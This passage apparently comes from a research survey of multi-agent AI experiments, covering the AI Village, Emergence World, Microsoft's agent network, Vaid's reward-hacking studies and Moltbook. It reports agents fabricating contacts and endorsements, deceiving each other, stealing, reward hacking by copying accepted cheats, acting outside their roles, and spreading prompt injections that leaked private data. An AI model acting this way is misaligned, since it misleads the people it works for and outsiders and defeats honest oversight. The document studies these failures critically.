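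Reading the agents' reasoning won't always settle such questions. In another experiment that the survey describes, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still priced above the competitive level. Researchers could test for collusion more directly by switching off email in the Arena and comparing prices. They could then force one machine to cut its price for a week. If the others cut theirs in response and all the prices later rose again together, tacit collusion would be a likely explanation.

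## What long-running agent villages show

The non-profit AI Digest has run the AI Village since April 2025. Agents there carry their memories from one project to the next, and some have been there for more than a year, whereas a game in Vending-Bench Arena ends after one simulated year. The Village's agents run on models from rival companies, as agents in an open market would, but they usually share a goal and don't represent customers with opposing interests. This makes the Village a poor place to study bargaining, but a better one to study what happens when agents rely on each other's reports for months.

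### How the Village works

The Village has one agent for each model. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account, and all the agents share a group chat. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes the loop each agent runs in. The agent receives a prompt containing a description of its situation, its written memory, recent chat messages and its latest actions. It chooses one action, such as clicking a button or posting a message. The server carries out the action and sends a new prompt with a fresh screenshot.

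Months of history don't fit into a model's context window, so after every 40 actions the server prompts the agent to write down what to remember. The agent adds this note to its memory and starts a new session. When the memory grows too long, the agent shortens it. It can also search the Village's history, but only if it realises that it has forgotten something. Some agents dropped their Twitter accounts from their notes and never posted there again.

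The organisers set a new goal every one to four weeks in 2025, and usually every Monday by mid-2026. Goals have included raising money for charity, playing chess and reducing global poverty. Meanwhile, the Village has grown from 8 agent-hours a day to 216:

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | People in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 | No, or only at first |
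| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | No |
| June 2026 | Over 15 | 4 | No |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | Only in a separate Village of 11 agents |

The organisers' accounts differ on when they closed the chat to viewers. Binksmith gives August 2025, while Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts it midway through a sales contest that ended in mid-July. Both dates are after the agents' first fundraiser and first public event, so viewers could help with those.

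As of June 2026, the Village's organisers sent up to four steering messages a week, and agents needed their approval before contacting strangers. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a paper on testing agents in realistic settings, understates this human role by listing it as "setup-only".

### A contact list that never existed

In May 2025, the agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts to invite that did not exist.

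*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) describes a habit that may explain the mistake. When o3 couldn't find real data, it often made up plausible placeholders. When it later shortened its memory, it could keep the placeholders but lose the fact that it had invented them.

The other agents went along with o3, which Tekofsky attributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. Once several agents had accepted the list, each could find support for it in the others' messages, although all of that support originated with o3.

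Every agent lost more than eight hours to the list. The Village ran for two hours a day at the time, so this was at least four working days, or about a sixth of the 48 hours that AI Digest records for the goal. The agents eventually held their event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

Another of o3's inventions during the same goal didn't last as long. Viewers had urged the agents to vote on whether o3 should remain their leader, and o3 reported a result in its own favour without checking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then checked the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. One agent's check was enough to correct the group, which had no original record to consult about the contact list.

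### When sharing information helped

In August 2025, the agents competed to complete as many online games as they could in a week. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. According to Tekofsky, the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared messages, agents stuck with the first game they found, much as the shopping agents in *CAVEAT* stopped at the first page of products.

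One of the two kinds of shared claim was easier for other agents to test. An agent that hears a game is easy can try the game itself. But if it can't find a contact list, that is weak evidence that the list doesn't exist, especially since the agents regularly struggled to open each other's files.

Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can occur but not how often. The contact list shows that one agent's invention can mislead a whole group of agents on different models. The gaming contest is evidence that sharing information can also help, though this relies on a comparison with the repeated contest. Neither shows whether a shared chat does more good than harm, because that depends on how often agents share true and false claims and how much each hurts or helps them.

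Even an existence proof needs a reliable record of what happened. A model-written summary on AI Digest's timeline names Claude Opus 4.1 as the likely winner of the gaming contest, partly for finishing a game of mahjong solitaire. But Tekofsky writes that Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong without matching a single pair of tiles. The summary may have repeated the agent's own claim. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026) advises researchers to treat an agent's account as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

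### Selling T-shirts and raising money

In the sales contest, four agents each opened an online shop and competed to make the most profit. Claude Opus 4 made $126, compared with about $40 for its competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place, though it blamed faulty software.

Sales came to about $200 in total, so a few orders could have changed the ranking. The customers were often viewers of the Village, so the result is a weak guide to how well the agents would sell to strangers. The contest also depended heavily on skill with a mouse. An agent that can't operate a shop's website might do well if it could list products through a text command.

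The fundraisers show more clearly why such totals are hard to interpret. In spring 2025, four agents raised $1,984 for charity in 38 days. A year later, much more capable models raised only $510, although the organisers aimed for a similar number of running hours. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) offers three reasons: fewer people were following along, viewers could no longer join the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty.

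The loss of viewers could explain the whole drop. Viewers were the main donors in 2025, and an audience a quarter of the size would have given about $500 even if the agents were equally persuasive. Comparing donations per viewer in the two years would test this. The closed chat also matters because viewers had helped the 2025 agents with their work, so the earlier total partly reflects human effort.

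But the agents' choices probably contributed too. In 2026 they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich adds in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) that the agents put more work into proving that the fundraiser was genuine than into finding donors. She notes that they also had rules against contacting strangers, which the 2025 agents initially did not have but later prompted the organisers to introduce.

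The models, the audience and the rules all changed between the two fundraisers, so the totals can't show which generation of models was better at raising money. A fairer comparison would run old and new models at the same time, under the same rules, with separate donation pages and equal publicity.

Comparisons within a single goal avoid some of these problems. In a chess tournament in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Sonnet 3.7 completed 8. While building an online museum that December, they produced 18 and 8 exhibits respectively. These counts are better evidence that newer models work faster, although they don't measure the quality of the chess or the exhibits.

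### How a rejection became an endorsement

In autumn 2025, the agents built a tool that helps people find out which poverty benefits they can claim, and later a daily puzzle game. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting the two projects to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

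Tekofsky traces how one claim grew. The charity Heifer International declined the benefits tool in separate replies to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity must have reviewed the tool to reject it, so it told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof". The other Claude agents repeated the claim and made it stronger, until Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim.

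The puzzle-game emails resemble the contact list case, but they show that agents can start making false claims without another agent misleading them. Most of the Claude agents wrote accurate messages at first, then began inventing users or testimonials after about five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5, for example, claimed that major healthcare organisations had adopted the game.

That delay makes the comparison with other models less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, and Tekofsky suggests it may have been the Village's most reliable model. But most of the Claude agents might also have looked honest if they had stopped after five puzzle-game emails. GPT-5 also sent seven, and they already included made-up endorsements.

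At the end of 2025, agents given the goal of performing "acts of kindness" sent unwanted thank-you emails, including one that angered the programmer Rob Pike. Because of incidents like this, the organisers told agents not to send unsolicited messages. The software developer Willison (2026) cites the email to Pike to argue that people should approve any action by experimental agents that affects outsiders. The Village now requires human approval before an agent contacts someone for the first time. This rule protects strangers, but observers can no longer see whom the agents would contact if nobody checked.

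### Searching for stated lies

The false emails prompted the organisers to look for intentional deception. They reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. Some agents reported fake web addresses, and others reported actions they had never taken.

That is about one case in 1,700 summaries, which doesn't measure how often agents lied. Many of those summaries must have covered routine steps, such as opening a file, in which the agent had nothing to lie about. The review also could find an intention only if the agent expressed it and it appeared in the summary of the agent's reasoning.

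The emails show how much such a count can leave out. A majority of the 300 emails means more than 150, over twice the number of cases in the review. Yet Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the reasoning behind the Claude agents' emails. In one case, an agent invented user numbers after reasoning only that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance". It makes no difference to the charity or journalist reading the email whether the agent knew the numbers were false.

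The count does show that deliberate fabrication occurs. In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the team had never noticed an agent planning a lie in its reasoning and then telling it. Three months later, the systematic review reported 64 such cases. The team had not found them by watching the agents and reading highlights.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and wrote about it in the magazine *Asterisk*. She argues that its agents lose important context when they shorten their memories, can't tell when a task is finished, and treat agreement among themselves as evidence.

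One example of the memory problem comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which noticed that agents on a social network were repeating themselves and listed some threads to avoid. According to Tekofsky, when Gemini later shortened its memory, it kept the rule but replaced the practical reason with a dramatic warning that the threads could cause "context collapse".

Agents have trouble finishing tasks partly because they make their projects too large. In one discussion, agents planned a scavenger hunt for people. Within five minutes they had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and an event spanning 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the previous ones, but together they made the project impossible.

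The clearest evidence for Kozobarich's point about agreement comes from a 2026 game in which the agents built a video game together while a secret saboteur tried to slip references to eggs into the code. Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, and Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied it, even after Opus 4.6 produced the message with its timestamp. Other agents began to doubt the record, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading "unverified information".

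This is more worrying than the contact list because the agents had the correct evidence in front of them, and a confident denial still made several of them less sure of it. But any message in the game might have been a trick, so some of their doubt was reasonable. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (2026) that only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 deceived the group, each on its second attempt.

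Kozobarich concludes that better models won't automatically make better groups. The episodes support this as a warning, but several of her examples involve 2025 models, and some of the failures, such as memory loss, could happen to an agent working alone. To find out how much the group contributes, researchers would need to give the same models the same tasks both alone and in a group.

### The group as a cure

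In June 2026, other agents in the AI Village helped correct Gemini 2.5 Pro's false belief that a hostile adversary controlled its computer. The organisers had asked them to help, and several told Gemini that it was probably wrong and urged it not to dismantle its firewall. After running some network tests, Gemini accepted that the computer worked. The exchange took nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026), and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later.

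None of the other agents shared Gemini's belief, the organisers had told them to help, and a test could settle the question. The agents looking for the 93 contacts had none of these advantages. The improvement was also limited, as Gemini returned to its assigned goals but was no better at them, and it now blamed ordinary software bugs. According to a later model-written summary in AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2026), Gemini's retraction "didn't hold for long".

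### The newest findings

*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026) compares the Village's agents with those in an OpenAI research cluster that had organised themselves into teams and drifted from their assigned tasks. It reports that some Village agents also appoint themselves leaders. DeepSeek-V3.2 does so most often and has misled other agents at the highest rate the organisers have detected.

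Agents vary in how readily they follow such leaders. Sonnet 4.6 refused to help DeepSeek impose an invented performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the agents had to train their own leader, Opus 4.7 immediately accepted an inadequate plan from GPT-5.5. The organisers suggest that Opus 4.7's memory had primed it to seek consensus.

Outright refusal seems to be rare, at least in dealings with Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Digest counts 450 requests from other agents to Gemini, which accepted 96% of them, and 155 requests from Gemini to other agents, which accepted 97%. Most of these requests may have been sensible, so the figures don't measure gullibility. But they do suggest that an agent would have had to notice a bad request among many that it would normally accept.

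The organisers acknowledge that they searched the Village's history for events that matched the OpenAI incident. The matches are weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it, because a search through the dataset's roughly 123,000 chat messages would probably find a parallel for almost any incident. Some of the organisers' observations also don't match the incident. Village agents given impossible goals, such as ending poverty, haven't resorted to desperate measures. The organisers suspect this is because nobody rewards the agents for succeeding.

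By November 2026, the agents were working on a live map of the world's AI agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then one of the oldest models there, approved a change to the project after checking three of its twelve items. GPT-6 Astra told it several times to stop acting outside its role. Gemini promised to stop each time, then acted on a go-ahead meant for another agent. This account comes from a model-written summary, but any group that mixes stronger and weaker agents could have the same problem, since a stronger agent's instructions don't make a weaker one reliable.

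### Traits and accidents

The Village has had only one instance of each model, with one exception. The panic seen in Gemini models, the exaggeration in Claude models and the tendency of DeepSeek models to take charge may therefore reflect the history of a particular instance rather than the model itself. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its memory that a website was broken, it read that note before its next attempt and was readier to blame the website again. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh instance would have developed the same pattern.

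Longer observation doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two models are identical, each new agent has a 20% chance of becoming convinced early on that its computer is broken, and its memory then preserves that belief. With one agent per model, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) that exactly one of the two develops the belief. An observer would then see the agents behave differently for a thousand hours, even though the models are the same. Running twenty fresh agents per model would be far more informative than watching the same two for another thousand hours.

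Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with two instances. The organisers added the second in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to check whether the Village's own scaffold was limiting agents' performance. Binksmith reports no major difference in competence between the two over four months.

Their social roles do seem to have differed. By AI Digest's count, the original Opus 4.5 gave other agents 0.3 more instructions an hour than it received, while the copy received 0.2 more than it gave. That is a gap of 0.5 an hour. Across their chat room, the balance of instructions given over those received ranges from +1.0 an hour for DeepSeek-V3.2 to −0.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two Opus agents had different scaffolds and different histories, so either could be the cause. But two agents on the same model can differ more than many agents on different models, so it is risky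 to attribute DeepSeek's score to the model itself.

### What replays have added

Tests with fresh memories give better evidence about models. When the organisers gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and again proposed made-up details. When they asked agents with fresh memories to build a personal website, o3 invented a human owner named Alex Doe. These tests suggest that o3's habit of inventing data came from the model itself, though its history in the Village may have added to it.

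In a few other experiments, a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals. Tekofsky reports that it was typically about as effective as the whole group. If this holds up, the benefits of extra agents were roughly cancelled out by the time they made each other lose. Some agents might also look more capable outside the Village, where no other agent would send them looking for a list that doesn't exist. But the comparison is informal, and success at goals like organising an event is hard to score.

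Tekofsky acknowledges that the Village's general-purpose scaffold is another limitation, because an agent that fails to send an email through a website might succeed with a dedicated tool. The organisers also keep changing the prompts and tools, and have published a log so that researchers don't mistake a new instruction for a new habit. Since June 2026, researchers have been able to request the full data, including about 165,000 memory entries. They could use these entries to find when the contact list first appeared in each agent's memory, and whether any agent recorded a doubt that it later dropped.

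The memories are ordinary text, so researchers could also move them between models. They could give Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory to a Claude agent, start a new Gemini agent with no memory, and give both the same task on a working computer. The memory would probably be the cause if only the Claude agent blamed the computer for its mistakes, and the model would probably be the cause if only the new Gemini agent did.

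## How the mix of agents changes behaviour

An agent's behaviour may depend on the agents around it as well as on its model and its memories. An agent that is honest among copies of itself might start lying when its neighbours lie, and a quarrelsome agent might become calmer among peaceful ones. If so, single-model tests won't predict how a model behaves in an open ecosystem.

### What would show a companion effect

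To test whether the mix of agents changes a model's behaviour, researchers would run the model in the same role, with the same rules and tasks, and change only the other agents. Any consistent difference in its behaviour would then be due to those agents. *BazaarBench* mainly did the reverse, changing the model behind 20 of the 100 agents in a market and keeping the other agents fixed.

A mixed group can behave differently from a single-model group even if its agents don't influence each other. Suppose ten agents running one model commit no thefts, and ten running another commit 100 in total. If every agent behaves as it did before, a group with five of each should commit about 50, so only a total well away from that, such as 10 or 90, would be evidence of influence.

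The comparison also needs many runs, because agents in the same run react to each other. If all ten agents in a run join one feud, that is closer to one observation than to ten.

### A town with four models

*Emergence World*, the 15-day simulation introduced earlier, comes closest to making this comparison with live agents from several companies. Its ten agents live in a town where their location determines what they can do. They vote at the town hall, do research at the library and file complaints at the police station. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero, and recharging takes credits, which agents earn by pitching their achievements to each other. A proposal that gets 70% of the votes can change the rules or remove an agent.

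The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have tools for all three. The instructions describe physical violence as criminal but also list punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "influence", one of the needs each agent must maintain. The agent in the role of conflict mediator has instructions to use "physical confrontations".

Besides the four single-model worlds, there was a mixed one with three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

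| World | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 183 | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | None |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | The most votes, about 55% in favour |

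The crime totals come from the company's blog post on *Emergence World*, except for 237, which is the total in the paper's breakdown by agent. The reason for the gap between the two sources is unclear. The voting figures cover whole worlds, so they don't show whether Claude agents, for example, became more willing to vote against a proposal when placed alongside agents built on other models.

Fewer agents survived in the mixed world than the other worlds would suggest. Every Claude and Gemini agent survived when placed only with its own kind, so the five in the mixed world should have survived too if the mix made no difference. Only three agents of any kind survived there, so at least two of those five died.

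The blog post says that crime in the mixed world levelled off when seven of the agents had died. The paper suggests that this could reflect "internal restraint", but a simpler explanation is that fewer agents were alive to commit crimes.

### The same models in mixed company

The *Emergence World* paper also compares how often each model broke an explicit rule in the two settings, as a share of all its actions:

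| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

If each model had kept its old rate, the mixed world would have had about 385 violations instead of 237. The Grok agents account for about two thirds of the difference, with 10 violations instead of about 105. The paper attributes their drop to the restraining effect of a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere it describes the Claude agents in the same world as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations.

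Grok's improvement may also come from the roles it was given, because the researchers didn't rotate the models among them. In the all-Grok world, trouble started within hours, when the intelligence specialist, Blackbox, punched the conflict mediator, Anchor. The resource strategist, Flora, then robbed Anchor. In the mixed world, Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini, so Grok no longer had either role.

The researchers argue that how often an agent breaks rules depends on its model, not its role. Their example is Kade, the risk researcher, which broke rules in 0.07% of its actions when running on Claude and 3.6% when running on Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed world and the Grok figure from the all-Grok world, so the other agents changed along with Kade's model. Rates also varied widely between agents on the same model. In the mixed world, Flora and Anchor both ran on Gemini, but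 Flora broke a rule in 7.8% of its actions and Anchor in 0.6%.

### Whether Claude learned to steal

The blog post claims that peaceful Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when mixed with other agents. In the paper's logs, only one of the two Claude agents, Kade, did so, and only in a single episode. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, broke no explicit rule.

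Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world, which is the paper's only comparison with the same model in the same role. The comparison is weak because, if Kade's rate were one episode of violations per 4,122 actions in both worlds, it would still have no episodes in 1,826 actions about 64% of the time. The other nine agents in the all-Claude world also committed no violations. If all ten were as active as Kade and shared the mixed-world Claude rate of one episode per 8,168 actions, the chance of no episodes would be about 11%.

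The episode also looks more like retaliation than a change of values. Nobody in the all-Claude world burned down Kade's home, so we can't tell from that world how Kade responds to arson. Retaliation is still an effect of the other agents on Kade, and it would matter in a real market. But the blog post's stronger suggestion, that a safe agent "learns" unsafe norms from its peers, would need evidence that Kade went on to rob agents that hadn't harmed it.

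The Claude agents were more honest in the mixed world than in the all-Claude world. The all-Claude world had the most confirmed deception of any world, with 18 messages in which agents claimed to have no credits and begged for more while they still held some. In the mixed world, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, none of them by Claude agents. Because one lie sent to five neighbours counts as five messages, the 18 messages represent only a handful of incidents. Even so, any judgement of whether mixed company made Claude worse should consider this drop as well as Kade's thefts.

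### One reported run per world

The researchers ran each of the five worlds "several times", without giving a number, and reported figures from one representative run of each. They say the general outcome was the same every time, which makes it less likely that, for example, the collapse of the all-Grok world was a fluke. But the published figures don't show how much the violation rates varied between runs. The difference between 5.3% and 4.2% for Gemini could easily be chance. Grok's tenfold drop is harder to dismiss as chance, but the figures don't show whether it recurred.

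The researchers make no causal claims about the models and call their observations illustrations. The results therefore show only that a group of agents running on four models can behave unlike any of the single-model groups, and that a Claude agent can steal when provoked.

Press accounts left out some of this caution. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) gives the 183 and 683 crimes without mentioning that each figure comes from one of several runs. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers said models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok agents were fighting within hours, so that can't explain their behaviour.

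### Microsoft's network of more than 100 agents

A network inside Microsoft had more agents, with longer histories, but less variety. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. Agents could post in a public forum, message each other privately, schedule meetings, pay each other and trade goods in a marketplace. They also voted posts up or down, and an agent with a low reputation lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had been talking to each other for weeks.

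In one test, the researchers sent a single malicious message to one agent in a group of six. The message reached all six, and each disclosed private data before passing the message on. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The exchange used over 100 model calls, which were charged to the agents' users.

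Huang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one that ran the test, later wrote that such messages had spread through more than 100 agents. The original account gives that number only for the whole platform, and the test group had six agents. Both accounts report the same twelve minutes and 100 model calls, so Huang and colleagues probably confused the size of the network with the number of agents the message reached.

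In another test, the researchers manipulated an agent into posting a false accusation against a second agent and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, but the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented supporting evidence, and one that called the thread a "witch hunt" got more downvotes than upvotes.

Microsoft Research argues that nobody could reproduce these failures by testing agents in isolation. That is true of the spread, but researchers could test one step of it by sending the malicious message to a single agent and recording whether it gives up the data. Without that test, it isn't clear whether the presence of other agents made each one more likely to comply or whether each would have complied anyway. The full chain suggests that compliance was common. If each agent had the same chance of complying and this was the only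 attempt, that chance would have to be above about 60% for a chain of six to have at least a 5% chance of completing.

All the agents ran on OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5), so the results don't show what agents from other developers would have done. Even a few agents that refused to forward the message could greatly reduce its spread. If half the agents refused and each of the others forwarded it to one more agent, the message would reach only two agents on average, including the one that stopped it.

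A few agents on the platform also showed early signs of defence, posting security warnings without being told to. One wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Agents can apparently spread caution to each other as well as false accusations. But the account gives no refusal rates, and agents that had already seen attacks might have become warier anyway. Hiding the post from half of a group of new agents would show how much it helped.

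### How one accepted cheat changes a team

Controlled experiments can isolate what an agent picks up from other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and recorded the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About 80% of these ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

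The experiments were about reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem, while a cheating agent could write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

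In teams, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. Code was automatically labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to being in a team. The sentence explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given it. *Emergence World* has no similar check on whether a difference between worlds comes from the companions or from something else.

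In the later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the influence of teammates. The cheats came from live teammates, so they would have appeared more often on problems where agents were likely to cheat anyway.

A later experiment avoids this problem because Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained:

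| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. For GPT-4.1, a single example turned cheating from an exception into the norm.

### Permission, method and peer pressure

An accepted cheat gives an agent working code, and its label shows that the grader accepts such code. Both seem to matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

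Who wrote the cheat mattered less. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 still copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. The agents learned from the record what worked, and would probably have learned much the same from a manual, so "peer pressure" is a misleading name for most of the effect.

The cheating habit carried over to a second problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose record on the first problem had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the habit.

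### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and the code was unlabelled. 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

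However, none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated, even though they also had a planted cheater among them. They made up a third of all agents in the networks. A bad example can therefore spread widely on one task and not at all on another. Two problems are too few to tell which outcome is more typical.

Warnings gave some protection, as they seem to have done on Microsoft's platform. When the honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. Marketplace operators who want honest agents to influence the others would therefore need to act on their warnings before approving a bad listing.

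### Whether the effect crosses between models

The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid then showed other models a cheat that had been accepted, and all the OpenAI models and two small open models cheated more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat, so its true rate of copying is probably below about 3.5%.

These agents read a record that Vaid had prepared rather than working in live teams with other models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that cheating can spread between models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, they found that agents on small open models can get stronger commercial models to cheat. A company that tests only its own capable agents could therefore miss the risk of a much weaker partner getting them to cheat.

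Resistance may also depend on the setting. Vaid reports that Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The later experiments suggest the opposite about the two companies' models. The versions and tasks differed, and Hu and colleagues note that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it can't make the cheat work. That explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time.

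### How the three kinds of evidence compare

| Study | What changed between conditions | Repetition | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergence World* | Companions, and the roles each model filled | One reported run per world | Four, living together |
| Microsoft Research | No comparison group | Individual cases | None, only OpenAI models |
| Vaid | Usually one feature of the record or messages | Often 84 agents per condition | Several, but not in live mixed teams |

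Vaid's experiments are by far the best evidence that seeing how another agent behaves can change an agent's own behaviour. But they cover only one kind of misconduct in one kind of task, without users or competitors. *Emergence World* has the right mix of agents but too few repeated runs. Microsoft's network is the most realistic, since its agents had real users and weeks of shared history, but it had no comparison group, so the influence of other agents can't be separated from weaknesses each agent already had.

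Live teams that mix models have not been tested, but Vaid's figures can be used to predict how one would behave. In a team of four GPT-4.1 agents, each with a 9% chance of cheating in the first round, an agent has about a 25% chance of seeing at least one teammate cheat. Given how GPT-4.1 responds to one accepted cheat, that agent would be expected to cheat about 28% of the time in the second round. If its three teammates were instead GPT-5.6 Luna agents, each with a 44% chance of cheating in the first round, it would see a cheat 82% of the time and would be expected to cheat about 72% of the time in the second.

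The calculation assumes that agents cheat independently in the first round, and it ignores the extra effect of a second or third example. Even so, the predicted gap is large enough to test with a few dozen teams of each kind. Finding the gap would show directly that a group of GPT-4.1 agents is a poor guide to how GPT-4.1 behaves among other models. For Claude Opus 5.5, the same reasoning predicts almost no cheating in either team.

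## Live networks and markets of agents

Agents also interact in places where no researcher chooses the models or sets the tasks. The best known is Moltbook, an online forum for agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026. Researchers can compare the testbeds with Moltbook and with a few loosely controlled trials that use real tools and real goods.

### Who could join Moltbook

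Moltbook works like Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. An owner registered an agent by claiming it in a tweet. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model of the owner's choice to tools, memory and a schedule, so they could use models from any developer.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. The site soon claimed 1.5 million, but the security firm Wiz found that these belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. One person could register hundreds of agents with a simple program.

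People could also pose as agents. Journalists at 404 Media found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours because of the breach. It later added a puzzle that a model can solve faster than a person, but a person could have a model solve it and then post whatever they liked.

By June, Moltbook listed about 2.9 million registered agents and described about 207,000 of them as human-verified. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that about 185,000 active agents had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Most registered agents have therefore probably never posted.

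### Spam, scams and copied posts

Li analysed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from Moltbook's first two weeks. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, often within a second of each other. After the platform intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%.

Owners could profit from attention. A cryptocurrency token that launched alongside the site rose by more than 1,800%, and many posts promoted such tokens. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, including some that posed as trading bots and stole passwords.

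Li also cites researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory, who found prompt injections in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. If these were spread evenly, an agent that read 100 items would have a 93% chance of reading at least one. Nobody can tell from the forum how many agents obeyed the injections, because an agent that leaked a password, for example, would do so from its owner's computer. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, the server recorded every payment that followed an injection.

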